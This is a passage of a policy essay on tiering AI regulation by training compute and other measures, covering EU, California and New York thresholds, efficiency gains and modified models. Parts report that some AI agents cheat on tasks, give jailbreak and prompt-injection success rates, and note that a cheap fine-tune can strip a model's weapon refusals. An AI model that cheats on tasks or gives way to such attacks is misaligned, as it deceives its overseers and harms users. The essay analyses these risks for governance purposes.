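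Models also rank differently depending on which behavior is tested. Gray Swan also tests indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds at 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, at 2.3 percent, although Google's models cheat more often than the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company choosing an agent to read email from strangers might well prefer Gemini 4 Argon despite the cheating.

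### Skill in one dangerous field

A model can also be stronger or weaker at hacking than its general capability would suggest, and a developer can deliberately change this. Google tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a variant of Flash, to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Google says it matches frontier models at both tasks, although Flash is the company's cheaper line. Plumb gives the model's score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, as 86.2 percent.

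The tuning probably added little to the training compute, so a compute threshold is unlikely to separate the two variants. In that sense, the case supports critics who want tiers to account for particular dangers.

But one variant's score doesn't show how much of the skill came from the tuning and how much from programming ability that the ordinary Flash shares.

Google offers the ordinary Flash to everyone but the Cyber variant only to trusted testers and governments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has separate assessments for weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

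A model can be dangerous in one of these fields even if it trails the frontier. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Yet in a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users. This suggests that a tier reserved for the most capable models can miss a serious hazard from models just below it, though the test doesn't show how often criminals could repeat such attacks against real targets.

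### One model, two releases

Comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with Claude Mythos 5.2 comes close to a controlled test of safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

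A hacker who got hold of Mythos could do more with it than with Fable, even though they have the same training compute and the same underlying abilities. A tier assigned to the model can't separate them, however many tiers there are. It isn't clear which release poses more risk overall, because Mythos gives more dangerous help to a small, vetted group, while Fable is open to a far larger public, including people who will try to break its safeguards.

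Those attempts sometimes work. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons has a 2.9 percent chance of success for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success against Astra would exceed 50 percent after 24 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and getting past a safeguard is far from building a weapon, but Gray Swan found that these defenses weaken under sustained pressure. A law that moved a model to a lower tier because of its safeguards would therefore rely on defenses that determined users can weaken.

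Duties that adjust within a tier can account for some of these differences. For example, Fable's filters and Mythos's vetting can each meet the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks. Protection against theft should be the same for both releases, because anyone who stole the underlying model would have it without the safeguards of either one.

### Where a second scale is needed

Adding more tiers based on general capability would separate older models from newer ones, but it would separate models by hacking skill only to the extent that this skill grows with capability. It would do little to separate them by how much they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models and among those that cheat least, and a five-tier scale would still put them at or near the top. Heavy duties may still be appropriate for them, since one lapse by a very capable agent can do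 more harm than many lapses by a weak one. But a duty to reduce cheating should depend on how much a model cheats.

A variation on the earlier example with invented numbers shows how much a single scale can miss. Suppose that a model's risk is the average of two scores, one for capability and one for behavior. Each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and neither predicts the other. Lawmakers sort models into *k* equal tiers by capability alone, with duties that fit the average risk in each tier. The mean squared mismatch is then

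(1 + 1/*k*²)/48

The 1 in the brackets comes from behavior, so adding capability tiers can't reduce it. The mismatch is 0.042 with one tier, 0.026 with two and 0.022 with four, and it never falls below 0.021 however many tiers there are. If lawmakers instead draw one line in the right place on the capability scale and one on the behavior scale, they also get four classes, but the mismatch drops to 0.010, which is lower than any number of capability tiers can achieve.

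With real scores, a second scale would add less if capable models also tended to behave well, or badly, because one score would then partly predict the other. The gain also depends on a reliable measure of behavior, and the experiments by Kouremetis and Vaid suggest that no such measure is ready to serve as a legal threshold.

Differences in safeguards need another remedy, because Fable and Mythos would get the same score on any scale that measures only the underlying model. To treat them differently, a regulator has to classify each release by who can use it and which safeguards are active. It also has to keep duties such as protection against theft attached to the model itself.

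## How tiers go out of date as the technology changes

Even a well-placed threshold will sort models differently after a few years. The number in the law stays the same while developers learn to build equally capable models with less training, and users learn to get more out of existing models. Compute thresholds are especially likely to go out of date because they rely on a steady relationship between the compute used to train a model and what the model can do. Thresholds based on test results also go out of date once the best models reach the maximum scores.

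### Better training methods

Developers keep finding methods that get more capability from each operation, such as more efficient model designs and cleaner training data. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* every year. A capability that takes *C* operations today will then take *C*/*g*ᵗ operations in *t* years. If *g* is 3, what takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^25/27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, three years from now. The result depends heavily on *g*:

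| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^22 | 2.9 years |

At the threefold rate, a model trained three years later could have the same skills as one at the bottom of the EU's upper tier but fall well inside the lower tier, where its developer's duties would be mainly paperwork. At the fivefold rate, the later model would fall below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

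Models just above the threshold also become more capable over time. If training efficiency triples each year, then after three years 10^25 operations achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 at the start. A new model that barely crosses the threshold is then far more capable than the ones lawmakers had in mind when they set it.

Outsiders can only estimate *g*, because the leading companies say little about their methods. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, guesses that methods that became available in 2026 made each operation of pretraining worth about three times as much. That is one commenter's guess about one year's methods, so it gives little idea of the long-run rate.

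More evidence comes from pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which would be 8 for this model. A lower loss or perplexity means better predictions.

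Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Bigger training runs also lower the loss, so this isn't a direct estimate of *g*. Progress in the models' measured capabilities didn't speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

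Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts many problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, when models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

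Two models can have the same loss and very different abilities. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to a larger gap between two OpenAI models with about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127, while o3, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The tests were run in different configurations, so small gaps may mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is hard to dismiss.

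A threshold on total training compute can count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the same total can now produce different amounts of capability, depending on how a developer divides it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. EU lawmakers chose 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when most gains in capability still came from pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

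Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", creates a harder accounting problem. The student picks up much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the compute. Suppose the teacher has 100 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, while the student's own training takes 5 × 10^24. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion tokens of teaching material would take about 2 × 10^23. An explanatory passage of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data toward the total, which brings the student to 5.2 × 10^24, still about half the EU's threshold. Adding the teacher's training as well would bring the student to about 50 times the threshold.

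In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) offer guidance on how to attribute compute in such cases and ask for a clearer definition of "cumulative" compute. They suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in a released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Any rule a regulator chooses will draw objections. If it ignores the teacher model's compute, a student model can inherit frontier skills and stay in the lower tier. Counting that compute in full would impose a very large model's duties on a tiny student that learned one harmless skill from it.

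### More capability without more training

Some gains come after training ends, so they aren't counted in the training compute total. One source is inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. A model with 100 billion parameters that reasons for 100,000 tokens before it answers uses about 2 × 10^16 operations, which is 100 times as many as for a 1,000-token answer but only two-billionths of the 10^25 threshold. The extra reasoning gives the user a better answer to a hard problem without changing the model's legal tier.

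A user can also run the model many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem on 20 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. This helps most where success is easy to check. An attacker can see whether a piece of code breaks into a test computer, but can't as easily tell whether any of ten recipes for a pathogen works. More inference compute will therefore raise some risks much more than others.

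Tools have a similar effect. A model that can only write code has to get it right without testing it. Once a developer connects the same model to a computer where it can run the code, read the error messages and try again, it can finish tasks it used to fail. A new tool can arrive months after the model's release, and from a different company.

Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They attribute this partly to computation at the time of use, synthetic data, and self-play, in which a model generates its own practice. They still consider training compute the best proxy available before release, because a company can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it.

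### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's post, published on December 4, 2026, gave Anthropic's own figures for training compute. It responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that, according to the post, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases "considerably less", including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

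backslashN reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. If it had covered only pretraining, reinforcement learning might have pushed some of these models past 10^26.

"Most" allows exceptions, which may well include the strongest models. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos having used more than 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. He takes it to mean that some of the Opus models released earlier in the year used less than that.

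Nesov, a well-informed outsider, had previously guessed that the first training run for the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If some of those models stayed below 10^26, that guess was too high by a factor of three or more. A regulator relying on outside estimates could have put those models in the wrong tier under California's law.

Some of the confusion comes from the unit itself, because chips can do arithmetic with numbers stored in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8 bits. A developer can do more 8-bit operations for the same money. Nesov says that 8-bit arithmetic is usually about twice as fast as 16-bit, but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. His old guess was in 8-bit operations, but he now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit ones, and fewer of them. If a law counts every operation equally, a change of chip can move a model toward the threshold or away from it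 without changing its abilities much.

### What follows for California and New York

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with laws on frontier AI. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, and California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. McCandlish described the same broad kind of total, so unless Anthropic's accounting differs from the statute's in some important way, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California law.

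Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer, so it must still have a safety framework. A company qualifies if it has at least one model above the line and revenue over $500 million, and Anthropic's largest models are probably above the line. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model doesn't apply to models below the line, and California's definition of catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models. Anthropic may still choose to publish the same information for its other models.

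The gap is wider for a newcomer. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has never trained a model with more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but its best model matches one of the record-setting Claude models below the compute threshold. California's law places no duties on this company because it isn't a frontier developer. Its revenue doesn't matter, since the revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

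The EU is in a better position. Its threshold is a tenth of California's, so the newcomer's model would be at eight times the EU threshold. A Claude model would have to use less than a tenth of California's threshold to escape the EU's presumption, and we can't tell from "considerably less" whether any did. Even if one did, the EU could still place it in the upper tier because of its capabilities, which California's definition doesn't allow.

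backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that would verify limits on AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since a dangerous model might not need one. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the new methods are worth a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26.

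California's line is exactly at that number, so if Nesov's guesses are right, a competitor using the newest methods could match Fable 5.0 without crossing it. Another threefold gain in efficiency would lower the compute needed to about 3.3 × 10^25, and a second would lower it to about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU's line.

California's act requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update definitions such as that of a frontier model. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced broader recommendations on November 18. They include state baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. If the legislature adopted standards for every company, it would matter less whether a model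 is above or below the 10^26 threshold.

### Reasons to lower a line and reasons to raise it

Whether lawmakers should raise or lower an out-of-date line depends on what the line is for.

If a compute threshold marks a fixed level of danger, better training methods are a reason to lower it. Suppose lawmakers chose 10^25 FLOP because models trained with that much compute could give useful help to a criminal hacker. Once models trained with only 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP can give the same help, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses most of the models that can give it.

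Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In their view, using compute to track a specific level of capability is getting harder because efficiency keeps improving. To keep picking out only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise whenever developers spend more on training. Epoch had already found more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, so by this standard the EU's threshold was arguably too low before its duties began to apply.

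The two purposes soon require very different thresholds. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, while the compute behind the leading models grows fourfold. After three years, a threshold that started at 10^25 would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 to track the original capability, or rise to 6.4 × 10^26 to keep its place relative to the leading models. The second figure is about 1,700 times the first.

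Another reason to raise a line is that society adapts. When a model first learns to find a certain kind of software flaw, attackers can use it against millions of unprotected computers. A few years later, software companies may have used similar models to find and fix most of those flaws, so the same skill does less harm. But a software company can send out a patch overnight, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. A single compute line may therefore be too strict for hacking and too lenient for biology.

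A regulator's limited capacity is another reason to raise the line. If its staff can closely examine 20 models a year and 200 cross the line, they can give each model only a tenth of the attention or skip most of them. A higher line would let them concentrate on the most advanced models. But this reason concerns only the regulator's staffing, and the models it stops examining would be no safer. Hiring more staff would solve the same problem without leaving any models out.

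A single threshold can't account for all of these reasons. A legislature that wants to catch every model with a given dangerous skill and also watch the most advanced models closely needs two thresholds, or a separate test for the skill. A threshold that moved automatically with the frontier would help only with watching the most advanced models.

### The EU's line since 2023

The threshold was contentious from the start, when France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups below it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware.

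Those two reasons support opposite changes to the threshold. Algorithmic improvements favor lowering it, because they let training runs that use less compute produce dangerous models. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 operations cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The phrase "state of the art" seems to favor raising it, as does the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models.

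Technical work on the question began soon after the political agreement. The Joint Research Centre carried out an internal study and concluded that it needed more research. From September 2024 to June 2025, it ran a pool of 15 outside experts with the Commission's AI Office. The study by Erben and colleagues, which came out of that pool and doesn't bind the Commission, calls for regular reviews of the threshold. They write that their recommendations "would likely have been different" a year earlier, so their own advice could also go out of date quickly.

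The Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged, so in December 2026 it is still 10^25 FLOP. The delay in updating it does less damage than it would in California, because the EU's threshold only creates a presumption. Wrongly including a model is easier to fix than missing one. A provider whose model is wrongly included has a strong reason to argue for an exemption, but the provider of an efficient model that falls below the threshold has much less reason to draw attention to it, so the Commission or its scientific panel may have to discover the problem themselves.

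### Models that change after classification

Developers also update models after training, and other companies modify them. A regulator then has to decide whether the changed model counts as the old one or a new one.

The Commission's guidelines treat a changed model differently depending on who changed it. If the original provider keeps developing a model after its first large training run, the result counts as the same model, and the provider's duties continue. If another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, the guidelines take that as an indication that the company has become the provider of a new model. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

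Suppose an open-weight model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that modifies it would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP to become the provider of a general-purpose model. If the company uses 10^22 FLOP, about 0.03 percent of the original compute, to remove the model's refusals to help with weapons, it doesn't become a provider, even though the modified version may be much more dangerous than the original.

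The rule is easy to apply, and it spares the many small companies and hobbyists who adapt a model to their own documents or language. Where it does apply, the Act limits the new provider's duties to the modification, so a company need not document the whole model again. But the rule has the same weakness as every compute threshold. As developers learn to change a model's abilities with less training, a modification that uses a third of the original compute will change what the model can do more and more.

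In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, also written for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose using behavior to decide whether a modified model counts as new. They observe that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. Faster code or new hardware can change how a model runs without changing its answers, while a small amount of training can change its answers without changing how it runs.

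They describe two methods. The more direct one is to test the original and altered models and compare both their ability profiles and their individual answers. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in the profiles. For example, two models could each get 80 of 100 questions right but differ on as many as 40, if each fails 20 that the other gets right.

The easier method is to use proxies, such as the type of fine-tuning and the amount of data and computation. The one-third rule is one such proxy. Pacchiardi and colleagues want researchers to check experimentally how well these proxies predict changes in behavior before anyone relies on them. They leave setting the thresholds to policymakers.

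Testing behavior would catch some changes that the one-third rule misses, but only if the tests cover the right subjects. In a test of 2,000 questions, 20 might concern dangerous virology. If fine-tuning raises a model's score on those 20 from 10 to 90 percent, its overall score rises by only 0.8 percentage points. A regulator that looked only at the overall score would probably miss the change. It would have to set separate limits for dangerous subjects, where even a few changed answers may matter.

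Models that keep learning from their users after release are harder still to test, since they have no finished version. In principle, a provider could show in advance that a given amount of further training will change the model's behavior by no more than a certain amount. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will arrive soon. Until one does, a regulator would have to retest the model at intervals and accept that it may change between tests.

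## Drawing tiers by training compute

Despite these problems, the EU, California and New York sort models by training compute, mainly because a developer can calculate it before training begins. But the compute figure is less exact than a threshold of 10^25 FLOP suggests, and it predicts some things about a model much better than others.

### Counting by hardware and by model

Developers can count operations in two ways. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the training run and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Erben and colleagues put utilization for language models at 20 to 60 percent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If a developer runs 10,000 of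 these chips for 26 days, or 2.25 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization, the total is

10^4 × 10^15 × (2.25 × 10^6) × 0.4 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The second method ignores the chips and applies the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

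6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

These totals match by design, but for 23 real models whose developers published enough detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so only those count toward its total. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them for each token gets the same total as the example.

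Pretraining the example model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. If the developer uses another 20 percent for reinforcement learning and other post-training, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU presumes that the model belongs in the upper tier.

So the model's tier depends on which compute is counted. The AI Act's explanatory passage includes fine-tuning, which would put the model in the upper tier. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, would count only pretraining, which would put it in the lower one. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and that developers would otherwise have to recount after every small update. That reasoning was soon out of date. By 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model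 on post-training, and Heim had co-written the study by Erben and colleagues, which counts post-training by default.

Even under that study's approach, the model could fall in the lower tier. The study would exempt minor components from detailed tracking if they total less than 20 percent of compute, unless the regulator asks for them. In the example, post-training is 1.8 × 10^24 out of 1.08 × 10^25, or 17 percent, so the developer might be able to leave it out. Erben and colleagues chose 20 percent because the two counting methods disagree by about that much even after averaging. The exemption is reasonable for a model far from the line, but near the line the exempted part can decide the tier.

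The choice of average can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other gives 1.4 times as much, 1.19 × 10^25. The main text of the study uses the geometric mean, √(*ab*), which is 1.006 × 10^25. Its annex uses the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is 9.9 × 10^24. Only the geometric mean is above the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP.

The counting rule matters far more for unusual training methods. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting the search makes the total several hundred times larger. Erben and colleagues would count it, because they include any computation that changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They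 would leave out failed experiments. They would also leave out the generation of reusable synthetic data, which the Act's explanatory passage counts.

### How well compute predicts capability

Compute predicts a model's loss, or prediction error, very well during pretraining. Loss falls smoothly as developers scale up the model, the data and the compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI data on 231 language models that show the trend clearly. But regulators care about what a model can do, because a low prediction error does not itself harm anyone.

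Erben and colleagues report that training compute correlates weakly with average performance over many tasks. They find the correlation good enough to forecast results on existing benchmarks, but report that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. On GSM8K, a mathematical reasoning benchmark, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80 percent of the questions correctly. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 percent by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data, which took about 2 percent of the compute used in its original training. With similar techniques, a 125-million-parameter model reached 63 percent.

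Part of the trouble is how people score tasks. Heim and Koessler point out that many scores are all-or-nothing, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is exactly right. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it solves the problem 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent of the time. Steady progress on the steps looks like a sudden jump on the task, and a regulator who had seen only the 11 percent score would have had little warning of the jump.

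According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They don't quantify these correlations, but if each were 0.8, for example, and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51² is 0.26).

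Even so, the most powerful models may still be among those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, but argues that frontier language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute. That claim is harder to defend now that Anthropic has set records with models below 10^26 FLOP. Compute is still a good way to tell a leading model from a university project, but a much worse way to rank the leading models.

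### Heim and Koessler's first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, but defend compute thresholds as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards those models need should then be based on tests. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency screens polluted sites. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it is.

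A measure used to decide how to protect a model against theft during training has to be available early. Developers plan large training runs in detail, so they can estimate the compute in advance. A capability test can't help at that stage because there is no finished model to test.

The measure should also be hard to falsify. When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider can confirm from its records how many were used and for how long, without seeing the model or its data. This works less well when the developer owns the data center or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators also investigate models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. However, that check can't distinguish a dishonest developer from an efficient one, and it would probably have flagged some of Anthropic's recent models.

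Finally, training cost rises with compute, so a compute threshold can spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, counting only chip rental. But they cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026. If the EU's threshold stays where it is, it will exempt fewer and fewer start-ups.

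Their argument implies that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and more reversible the duties that depend on it should be. Notifying a regulator costs little, so that duty can depend on compute alone. An expensive or permanent restriction should depend on a measure that tracks risk more closely. They think the EU's rules mostly fit this principle, because a provider above the compute threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and codes of practice can adjust the safeguards to the test results.

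Missing a dangerous model is worse than testing a harmless one, which is a reason to set the first compute threshold fairly low and keep the duties it triggers light.

### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler distinguish three places to draw the line. A line above the frontier covers only models trained with more compute than any existing model, whose abilities are the hardest to foresee. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, drew such a line at 10^26 FLOP. A line at the frontier also covers the best current models, so a government can check what developers say about them. In mid-2024, the frontier ran from about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's line was at the bottom of that range. A line below the frontier leaves a wide safety margin but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

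Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra was trained with about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. By that estimate, California's threshold of 10^26 is now near the bottom of the frontier, where the EU's was in 2024, and the EU's is well below the frontier. Neither legislature chose this change, which has turned a threshold for watching the few most advanced models into a cautious one with a wide margin.

Heim and Koessler think the EU should not let this happen. They read the Act's reference to the most advanced models as a group that changes over time, so they argue that the compute threshold has to rise with the frontier.

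### Hooker's and Cohere's objections

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns her essay into advice for policymakers, so the two are not independent. Cohere also develops models and would have to comply with the rules attached to any threshold its models cross.

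Hooker's central objection is that small models increasingly outperform large ones. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than Llama 3 with 8 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes this to better data and training methods. But her examples compare parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. By the six-operations rule, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 180 billion parameters and half a trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^23. The smaller model therefore ranks higher by the legal measure, which weakens her examples but not her point about better methods. Erben and colleagues reply that the EU can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, so it doesn't need to lower the threshold to catch every efficient one. This reply doesn't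 apply to California, which can't designate models below its threshold.

Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 as a threshold. She notes that larger models produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, but that these problems already appear far below either threshold. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators owe the public an explanation. They propose that a regulator decide how many of the leading models it wants to examine and set the threshold to capture that many. This would clearly justify a particular number, but the justification is based on the regulator's workload and gives little indication of where danger begins.

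A related complaint is that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can know whether a threshold is in the right place. Heim and Koessler argue that this uncertainty is a reason to test the largest models. Their argument supports using a threshold to trigger tests, but not using one to declare a model too dangerous to release without testing it.

Cohere emphasizes that capability isn't the same as risk. It compares measuring AI risk by compute to measuring the risk of electricity by wattage, which ignores whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. Google made a similar argument to EU lawmakers in 2023. Heim and Koessler largely agree, and think most legal requirements for AI shouldn't depend on compute. For example, rules on how AI is used should cover discrimination in hiring, and rules for all models should cover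 copyright.

Both critics warn that developers will game compute thresholds. Cohere expects some to use less training compute and compensate with other techniques. Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute with the same methods gives a less capable model, and therefore usually a less risky one. That holds for large cuts, but a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can trim it by about 6 percent, to 9.9 × 10^24, and leave the EU's upper tier with a model that is hardly any weaker. Any sharp threshold gives developers a reason to do this, and each extra threshold would give them another opportunity.

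In July 2024, Cohere objected that few existing models reached the thresholds, so regulators would concentrate on hypothetical dangers and neglect present ones. Within a year, more than 30 models were above the EU's threshold, and critics complained instead that it covered too many. The objection about efficiency has held up better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats Hooker's criticism and describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation by compute.

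### Fixed lines and moving lines

Hooker and Cohere want thresholds that adjust automatically. Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year, so that it covers, say, the top 5 percent on some measure. The cutoff would then depend on how many weak models are released. If developers release 200 models in a year, the top 5 percent is ten models. If hobbyists then release 800 more small ones, the top 5 percent becomes 50, although nothing has changed at the frontier. The regulator would first need a rule for which models to include.

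A tier could also cover a fixed number of models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, for example, classes a model as "frontier" if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. It also classes models as "large-scale" if they were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that stays fixed. Epoch AI found only two models above that threshold in 2020, while developers released more than 40 in 2023.

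A third option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning compared this with fixed thresholds in an April 2025 forecast. They projected that the total compute AI companies use would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 40 percent of it would go into training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027. They divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the size of the largest run.

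The table gives their median forecasts, followed in brackets by the range that covered 90 percent of the runs. The first three rows count all models released by the end of the year. The last row counts only those released during that year with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
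| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

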